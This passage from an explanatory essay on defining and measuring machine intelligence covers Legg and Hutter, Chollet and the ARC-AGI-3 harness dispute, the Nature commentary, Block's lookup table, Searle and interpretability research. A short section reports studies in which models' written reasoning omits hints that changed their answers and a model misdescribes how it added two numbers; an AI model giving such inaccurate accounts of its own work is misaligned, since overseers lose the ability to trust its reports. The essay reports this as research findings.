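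Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. Finding K requires identifying the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method can do this, partly because some candidate programs run forever and no procedure can always tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this limit and offer only a definition, leaving others to find tests that approximate it, just as statisticians test a sequence for randomness without proving that it is random. Legg and Veness tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

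K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A description that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference is never more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and that this length is small for any reasonable choice of machine. But even a few bits matter for simple environments, which carry most of the weight. Suppose another reference machine gave the first environment in the table K = 5 and the second K = 2. A would then score about 0.053 and B about 0.241, so B would be more intelligent.

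Hutter later co-wrote a paper that shows how serious this is. *Universal Intelligence* had identified a theoretical agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that changing the reference machine used for measurement can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The ranking therefore means little until somebody justifies a particular reference machine. The result does not affect the informal definition behind the formula, which already rules out the calculator and Deep Blue as generally intelligent.

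### Tests designed for people

Psychologists had been measuring intelligence with more practical methods for a century before Legg and Hutter. The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern test in 1905, with thirty short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A person with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists call whatever accounts for this pattern the general factor, or g. The psychometric approach treats intelligence as what such tests measure.

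The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many modern intelligence tests follow, arranges human abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026).

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They chose ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, and left out physical ones such as smell, touch and movement. A score of 100% means AGI. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

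| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, so 57% does not describe the best systems of late 2026, but GPT-5's profile is still informative. The model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult. People whose brain injuries prevent them from forming lasting memories would also lose points for memory storage, yet most of us would still call them intelligent. A score below 100% therefore shows that a system falls short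 of a well-educated adult, not that it has no intelligence.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores, because a high score in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the scores and taken the tenth root, GPT-5 would have scored zero. The objection affects how to interpret scores such as 27% or 57%, but not the definition of AGI, since the average can only reach 100% if every ability does.

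Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper doubt about giving machines tests designed for people. Using these tests means assuming that the test taker is not just a collection of separate tricks for answering test questions. That is safe to assume about a human being, and even about an ape, but a programmer could build a machine that is just such a collection. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. People who do well on number puzzles also tend to do well on other tasks, but the same correlation may not hold for machines.

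### Why skill might show nothing

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a new definition of intelligence on this doubt. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argues that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence in a machine.

1. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it.
2. People learn chess with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things, so good chess is a sign of intelligence in a person.
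3. A machine can play well because its developers built in the necessary knowledge or supplied enormous amounts of training data.
4. So the same level of play does not show that the machine has a general ability to learn.

Chollet says that unlimited built-in knowledge or data lets developers "buy" as much skill as they like. The lookup table for noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because it can play perfectly but has never learned anything and could not handle a four-by-four board. Chollet therefore agrees with the critics who stopped calling chess programs intelligent, and credits the intelligence to the researchers who made them.

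Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Judging this requires accounting for its priors (what was built in at the start), its experience (the practice or data it has had since) and how much the new tasks differ from anything it has practised. Suppose two people get the same mark on a Portuguese exam. One grew up speaking Spanish and took 600 hours of lessons, and the other spoke only Korean and took 300. They have equal skill, but the Korean speaker acquired it from a worse starting point in half the time. By Chollet's definition, the Korean speaker therefore seems more intelligent, at least at learning languages.

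This definition shares something with McIver's requirement that intelligence include learning and adapting to new situations. But it makes intelligence entirely a matter of getting better at things. A doctor who diagnoses a rare disease from knowledge she acquired long ago seems to be using her intelligence, even if she learns nothing from the diagnosis. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, takes a sensible middle position, doubting that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

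### The ARC tests and a disputed score

Chollet published his definition together with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on simple ideas such as objects and shapes, so that extra knowledge should not help. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so that memorising other puzzles should not help either.

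As scores rose, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, began to suspect that developers had found a way round this. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although the testers had given it only numbers and had not mentioned ARC.

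ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses small video games that are new to the player. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs, including those spent finding out how the game works. To score a level, the foundation takes the number of moves a fairly efficient human player needed, divides it by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. A machine that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a machine that needs fewer moves than the human gets a small bonus.

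The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it without training. It does not mean that an average person would complete every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision.

Six months later the picture had changed completely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put OpenAI's new model at 62.7%. On the same day, the foundation also reported 99.9% for the same model with a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a task and manages what it remembers from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference:

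- The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7% with it.
- The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with it.

OpenAI cited the higher figure at the launch and said Astra had reached the top of the test. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers have no access to the adapter. Many people also compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. TNW admits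 that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

OpenAI had explained its position in July, before Astra appeared. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's.

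The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses. Its paper describes one, built by researchers who had seen some of the games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game and left it at 0% in another. The people who wrote that harness had solved part of the problem. Remembering one's earlier reasoning is a different kind of help, because it is useful in any long task and human players do it without thinking. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", which suggests that much of the gap between its two scores came from forgetting. The 99.9% is therefore reasonable evidence of what OpenAI's whole system can do, but the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models.

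Either figure weakens McIver's case. In March, the scores below 1% were strong evidence that existing systems could not adapt to new situations. By September, Astra was adapting to unfamiliar games and, as Live Science reports, beating the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The foundation still denies that this proves AGI, because its games, unlike the world, are closed and predictable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry about Chollet's approach in general, that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

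The test also differs from Chollet's definition, which takes all of a system's experience into account, because the score counts only the moves made during the game. If a developer had trained a model on very many similar games, its quick play would partly reflect that training rather than intelligence. The foundation reduces this risk, but does not remove it, by keeping the test games private and making them different from the public ones.

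### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, before any of these scores, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson reports in an article for the university that they look for ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance within each (depth).

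Chen and his colleagues say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking, since no individual person is perfect or knows everything. They also deny that a single test could settle the matter. People judge one another's intelligence on accumulating evidence, and the authors sort the evidence for machines into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation.
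- The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the leading language models have reached the Turing-test and expert tiers, and that hardly any human reaches the superhuman one. If general intelligence required revolutionary discoveries, almost nobody would have it. This is a good reply to critics who raise the standard only for machines, but it doesn't do much to answer those who think that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, for instance, objects that a large enough lookup table could meet the definition without being intelligent.

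Maudlin and others commented on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Much of the discussion was about how the commentary handles three objections.

One objection concerns sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Children learn a concept from a few cases, while language models need vast amounts of text. The commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one. Elisa Freschi answers that this misses the scale of the difference. A baby learns to speak from far less language than a model needs, and she thinks the simplest explanation is that the baby recognises patterns while the model relies on sheer quantity. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepts the difference in data but asks whether it shows that the two processes cannot be compared.

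The chess masters show how the commentary's view differs from Chollet's. The two masters are equally good at chess, so if intelligence is performance, the years they spent don't matter. But if both had to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, most people would bet on the one who mastered chess in a year. That prediction depends on how fast each of them learns, which we can't infer from their level at chess. The commentary's reply therefore works if intelligence is defined by what a system can do, but not if it is defined by how the system learns. Evidence of how quickly a finished model learns a new task, such as its results on ARC-AGI-3, is more directly relevant to the question than the size of its training data.

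Another objection is that language models lack autonomy, since they do not set their own goals and usually act only when given a task. The authors agree that language models lack autonomy but deny that intelligence requires it. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked. Will Conner thinks this argument is much too quick. He says it is plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between areas, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. If so, the oracle may give excellent answers and still lack general intelligence.

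ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to part of Conner's proposal. A model that plays the games has to discover what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it, so it does form limited goals. But the testers set the overall aim by telling the model that it is playing a game and should win. A philosopher who requires a system to choose its own overall aims could accept Astra's results and still deny that Astra is generally intelligent.

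The authors also call the view that general intelligence requires a body an anthropocentric bias. They point out that people would happily attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner replies that Hawking did have a body. He says the more serious argument for embodiment is that a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which need not involve a human body.

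Daniel Story points out an apparent inconsistency. The authors define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, which is itself an anthropocentric standard. Some of those tasks, such as controlling one's movements, involve a body, so the alien might be highly intelligent without having general intelligence in their sense. The authors could fix this by saying in advance which tasks count, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they left out physical abilities. But the claim that AGI has arrived would then depend on a list that someone had to choose.

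Kenny Easwaran questions a different starting point, the assumption that humans have general intelligence. The authors mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They think Turing would have shared their assumption. Easwaran is not convinced, and notes that Turing's 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once outside its title.

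### A calculator, a chess engine, a crow and a language model

The definitions give different results partly because only some of them compare a system with people. Turing's game and the two definitions of AGI do, so a crow does badly on all three. Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's set no human standard, and a crow does better on them than a chess engine because it can learn where to find food, which people to avoid and how to get at something it has not seen before. A crow also remembers such things for a long time, the one ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

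The chess engine is again the hand-written minimax program. Legg and Hutter give the verdict on Deep Blue themselves, and the explicit denial that a calculator has general intelligence comes from the commentary. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to each case.

A calculator and a chess engine fail every test in the table, so there is a good case that they are not intelligent. The language model passes some tests and falls short on others. To argue that language models are not intelligent either, a critic has to choose a definition that they fail and explain why it is the right one.

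| Standard | Calculator | Chess engine | Crow | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Fails | Fails | Fails, because it cannot converse | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version with a persona prompt |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Very low | Higher than the chess engine | Probably higher than the chess engine, but nobody can calculate the value |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A few points at most, for arithmetic | Close to zero | Low, though it might score for memory | Not yet AGI in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% |
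| Chollet | None, because it learns nothing | None, because it learns nothing | Some, because it learns new tasks | Some, on the evidence of ARC-AGI-3, but how much is disputed |
| *Nature* commentary | Not generally intelligent | Not generally intelligent | Not generally intelligent by the human standard | Generally intelligent |

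## Does intelligence require more than the right behaviour?

Turing's imitation game and the *Nature* commentary both judge a machine by what it does. Someone who denies that AI is intelligent can accept all the results and still say that the right behaviour is not enough. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment about a lookup table.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers goes through them and records every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as somebody's Aunt Bertha would.

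The machine only searches these recordings. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine keeps the conversations that match everything so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. If the interrogator mentions the sunshine, the machine may print a remark about the forecast, but it never processes any information about the weather.

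The argument has three premises.

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a person could type in an hour.
2. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, the machine would be intelligent.
3. The machine only finds a recorded conversation and prints the next sentence, so it is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly. It also depends on how the replies come about.

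Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes the intelligence it displays to its programmers. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than how intelligent one person is compared with another.

Block's conclusion does not require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out only one of many ways of producing replies.

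Block uses a chess example to show that we already care about how people get their results. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so in effect they are playing each other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop admiring Jones's chess, although his moves would be as good as before.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, one of two replies that dispute Block's account of the machine, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If its programmers finished their work last year, for example, it could not discuss this morning's news. Block answers that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent.

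McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the machine is obviously unintelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its results in advance. For example, they can replace a program that squares whole numbers up to 99 with a list of a hundred answers. If researchers wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table in the same way. McDermott says we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program.

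This is a good reason to be less sure of Block's comparison with a toaster. But a defender of Block can say that the thinking happened while the procedure was working out the answers, and that the table only stores the results, as a printed book of logarithms stores the results of somebody's calculations.

### A table too big for the universe

There are 27^300, or about 10^429, possible 300-character messages made up of the 26 letters and the space. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, according to Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026). If every atom could store one message, storing all the messages would take about 10^349 universes.

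Most of these messages are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish does not help much. McDermott restricts the interrogator to common words plus a few invented names and punctuation marks, and still gets more than 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. Other estimates also come out far above the number of atoms:

| What the machine must store | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All 300-character messages in 27 symbols | 10^429 |
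| Conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 (Choi) | 10^400 |
| An hour's conversation of 100 meaningful sentences (Block) | 10^1,500 |
| An hour's conversation of about 50 exchanges (McDermott) | More than 10^17,000 |

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine using a table of memorized replies could keep talking under the laws of physics. He assumed, very generously, that it could store one bit in each Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom. Speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so every extra second makes the table roughly 100,000 times larger.

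On these assumptions, a machine the size of the observable universe would run out of replies after about 37 seconds. Making it ten times wider would add little more than half a second. Such a machine would also be far too slow, because no signal can cross it faster than light. When Shieber required the stored reply to arrive in time, the figure fell to 27 seconds, and a stricter limit on storage reduced it to 18. A machine a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

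Block knew about the problem of size and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If someone defined a widow as a woman who lives alone, we could refute that by imagining a widow who lives with her sister, without needing to find one.

Tim Maudlin gives the same answer in his 2026 comments on Daily Nous. He accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe but calls this "beside the point", because the example is conceptual. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, it is an open question how large such a system has to be. He adds that we now know from language models that it can be much smaller than the universe.

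Maudlin's reply is right about definitions, but his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he and the commentary disagree about. The table shows that behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but not that any particular machine lacks it. A machine that fits in a data centre cannot be conversing by looking up replies in such a table. Even if each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold an entire 300-character message, the model could store only a minute fraction of the 10^429 possible messages.

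In an earlier article, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses this fact to defend a weaker version of Turing's test. He grants that passing the test does not logically prove intelligence. But in computer science, an interactive proof can convince a questioner with overwhelming probability instead of certainty. Shieber argues that a machine of any physically possible size that keeps passing long conversations must have a general capacity to respond, because it could not have stored all the answers. He says this defeats only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might still succeed.

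A system can also be unintelligent without being a lookup table. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, needed only about 200 lines of code, and Block says it had no intelligence at all. He suggests that a machine might need only a smaller table if it also had "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. McDermott replies that no short list of tricks would shrink the table enough, and that anyone who managed to shrink it that much would be doing serious AI research. An intelligent program might simply be one built from enough good general methods. So if language models are not lookup tables, a critic has to say what else about how they work rules out intelligence.

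Maudlin treats our belief that other people are intelligent as an inference to the best explanation of their behaviour, and such an inference should use everything we know. A quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a shopper who knew that the store also sold convincing imitations would need to check more carefully. Similarly, Maudlin says, the same answer is better evidence of intelligence in a person without a phone than in a computer that a team of engineers built to produce such answers. This seems right, but it is a reason to examine how the computer produces its answers, and what we find could count for intelligence as well as against it.

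### Memorising and general rules

Choi tries to define the difference between the table and an intelligent process mathematically. He defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict another.

For example, a table of all the products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 100, about 6.6, by the table's 700 bits gives a density of about 0.01. A table that covers numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and takes up about 70,000 bits, so its density is only about 0.0002. The method for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if a description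 of fixed length can produce an unlimited number of independent outputs, and that a system is memorising if its description has to grow with its outputs.

This gives Block's machine a density of almost zero, which is the verdict most people want. But accepting Choi's standard means accepting Block's main point, because the standard depends on what is inside a system, so two systems with the same outputs can get different verdicts. For example, Choi says that an electronic circuit that adds numbers correctly up to a fixed length computes sums without knowing addition, because a circuit for longer numbers would need more parts.

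The standard is also easy to meet. A short program for long multiplication knows multiplication in Choi's sense, although few people would say it understands what a number is. Choi clearly distinguishes memorising from generalising, but generalising within one narrow subject falls far short of intelligence as McIver or the *Nature* commentary describes it.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) is meant to count against every program, not only the one crude kind that Block's example counts against. Searle imagines a man who speaks only English, shut in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man doesn't know what the characters mean, but he looks up their shapes, follows the rules for combining them and passes out answers that Chinese speakers find excellent.

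1. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, because he manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand Chinese.
3. So following a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. So a computer does not understand Chinese merely because it runs the right program.

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to focus on the man, because it is the whole system that understands Chinese. That system also includes the rulebook and the notes the man makes while working. He corresponds to a computer's processor, which is only one component. Similarly, no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

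Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A supporter of the systems reply can say that the memorised program forms a second system inside the man, which understands Chinese without his being aware of it. Searle thinks that only someone already committed to the theory would believe this.

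Our intuitions are not very reliable here, because nobody could memorise such a rulebook or carry out its instructions in a lifetime. The man's ignorance is also weak evidence about what goes on inside him, since people are not aware of how their brains work out the grammar of a sentence. But the systems reply only shows that the whole system might understand even though the man does not. Its supporters still need a positive reason to believe that the system does understand.

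Choi considers what the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room must contain. A Chinese speaker could ask the room to add any two numbers. A finite book can't list the infinitely many pairs, so it must contain general rules that give correct answers to questions its author never considered. This argument assumes that questions can be any length. In a one-hour test the number of possible questions is finite, but a table of answers to them would still be impossibly large. Choi then argues that wherever correct answers can be specified, meaning requires only the right procedures in the right order. Searle would reject this last step, because the man in the room could follow the rules for addition in Chinese without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers.

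Intelligence also differs from consciousness, which means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A system might solve difficult problems without experiencing anything, and an animal might feel pain but solve very few problems. The Chinese Room makes the two easy to confuse because readers imagine what it would be like to be the man. Shieber reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint that Searle is really asking for consciousness. Choi leaves consciousness out of his definition. Even if no computer has ever had an experience, the claim that AI is not intelligent needs a separate argument.

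### When a simulation is the real thing

The philosopher Edward Feser raised a related objection on his blog in February 2026. He argues that a definition of intelligence broad enough to fit a simulation begs the question. He compares it to defining gold as anything yellow and shiny. Pyrite would then count as gold, but only because the definition leaves out what makes gold different from its imitations. In the same way, someone who defines intelligence as success at cognitive tasks has already decided that a successful imitation is intelligent.

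Whether a simulation is an instance of the thing it simulates depends on what the thing is. Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. A storm consists of moving air and water, and the computer contains only numbers that describe them. But if a computer simulates a clerk adding up a bill, it produces a real total that the customer can pay. A simulated game of chess is likewise a game of chess. When a process consists of turning some information into other information, a simulation that does the same seems to be another instance of the process.

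Simulating much of what people call intelligence seems more like simulating arithmetic, which produces real answers, than like simulating a storm, which gets nothing wet. Mathematicians can check and use a simulated mathematician's proof, and travellers can follow a simulated navigator's route to the same town. But Beacom would say that a computer adding up a bill has only the symbols and no concept of a sum. If intelligence requires a grasp of concepts that the right operations can't provide, a simulation could get every answer right without being intelligent.

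Feser is therefore right that a definition cannot settle the matter by itself, but this applies to both sides. A critic also assumes the conclusion by defining intelligence as something no simulation could have. Each side needs a reason for its definition that the other could accept.

The analogy with gold has another weakness. Gold is defined by its atoms, which have 79 protons, so anything made of other atoms is not gold, however similar it looks. Intelligence seems different, because we would still call Block's Martians intelligent after learning that they work differently inside. It may be more like flight, which birds and aeroplanes achieve by different means.

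Block himself describes a harder case, in which a computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and so works out what you would type in reply to any question. This machine does not need an impossibly large table, because it solves the same equations again and again. Block still doubts that it is intelligent, since he thinks it only calculates the movements of particles. According to Shieber, Block made a similar claim about a computer that uses a description of a person's psychology, but said in 2002 that this claim went too far. His hesitation is understandable, because such a computer would go through steps corresponding to each step in the person's thinking, which the table does not do.

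### Linguistic form and the ELIZA effect

Bender applies a version of this criticism to today's chatbots. She says that large language models, though more complex than ELIZA, are fundamentally also "only manipulating linguistic form". Form means words and their arrangement, as opposed to what a speaker means by them. Someone who studied millions of pages in an unknown language might learn which words tend to follow which without learning what any of them meant.

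Bender explains why people believe otherwise by pointing to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding to computers that produce fluent language. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program ELIZA, made it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going by turning the patient's statements into questions. If a user typed "You hate me", the program could swap the pronouns and ask what made the user think so. Weizenbaum expected people to lose the illusion once they saw the rules. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program, and some psychologists were excited about using it to offer therapy more widely.

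Bender attributes the effect to how people understand language. Readers work out what a writer meant from both the words and what the writer probably knows, believes and wants. They do this automatically, so when they read a chatbot's reply, they imagine a mind behind it.

This is a strong reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands. But people would imagine a mind behind the text whether or not there was one, so the effect is not evidence against one. It also can't explain results that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as the scores on ARC-AGI-3.

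The claim about form is harder to assess, because people mean different things by understanding. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three approaches:

- Behaviourists look for competent performance.
- Functionalists look for internal states that are organised in the right way and have the right effects on one another.
- Supporters of grounding look for connections between a system's internal representations and the world, through perception and action.

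If understanding requires grounding, there is serious reason to doubt that a model that has processed only text understands, and less reason if it also processes images or controls a robot. For a functionalist, understanding depends on what happens between input and output. The fact that both are text doesn't settle the question, since a person who answers letters also turns written words into other written words.

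### What researchers find inside language models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a plausible account of how a model reached an answer is poor evidence of how it really did. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested the accuracy of such accounts by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. Among cases where a hint had evidently changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25%, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

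Interpretability researchers examine the calculations themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using units, called features, that are easier to interpret. One feature might be active when the text concerns Texas, and another when the model is about to name a capital city. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their findings by changing activity inside the original model.

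In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which the question had not mentioned, and these combined with features for capital cities to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which may reflect how often the two names occur together in its training text.

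In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Although the model produces one token at a time, it had selected a possible rhyme in advance and then written a line that led up to it.

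Block's machine could give all the same answers, but changing one entry in its table would change only one reply. By contrast, replacing Texas with California inside the model changed its answer to the right one for California, which suggests that the model was combining an intermediate fact with other knowledge. On a functionalist view, this is evidence of a simple kind of reasoning.

The researchers say, though, that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clear cases may not be typical. They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

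Bender argues that claims about what language models can do are unsupported unless someone can explain how a system gets its results. Interpretability research provides small parts of such an explanation, including for a small network that learned modular addition. This doesn't affect Searle's argument, because in his view features for Texas are still symbols in a program. But then no discovery about a program's internal workings could count as evidence of understanding, just as no accomplishment could count against Beacom's position.

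Other studies give critics stronger evidence. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could apply the concepts they define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones.

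The failure rate was 40% for both writing and editing. For classification, the reported rate was 55%, on a scale where 100% means doing no better than chance. Guessing would get half the answers right, so the actual error rate was about 28%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

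Although people sometimes recite definitions they can't apply, examiners can usually assume that someone who explains a rhyme scheme clearly will recognise a rhyme. The study shows that this assumption is unsafe for language models. Nguyen gives similar examples of what researchers call jagged intelligence, such as a model that can solve research-level mathematics problems but wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. Critics may infer that correct explanations are much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Defenders can reply that the models in the study were right more often than not, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised definitions, and that newer models may do better.

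These are failures of behaviour, so even someone who judges intelligence purely by behaviour can count them against the models. Block defined the behaviour he was discussing as requiring sensible replies to any remarks "whatever they may be". A model that defines a rhyme and then misses one has not met that condition, so it cannot be an example of a system that meets the condition but lacks intelligence.

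## Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Most definitions of AGI assume that people have general intelligence and ask whether machines have it too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's chatbots, rejects that assumption. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us.

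### LeCun's argument and Hassabis's reply

LeCun's case has two parts, one about people and one about every possible system.

1. An intelligence is general only if it can do well, or learn to do well, at any task at all.
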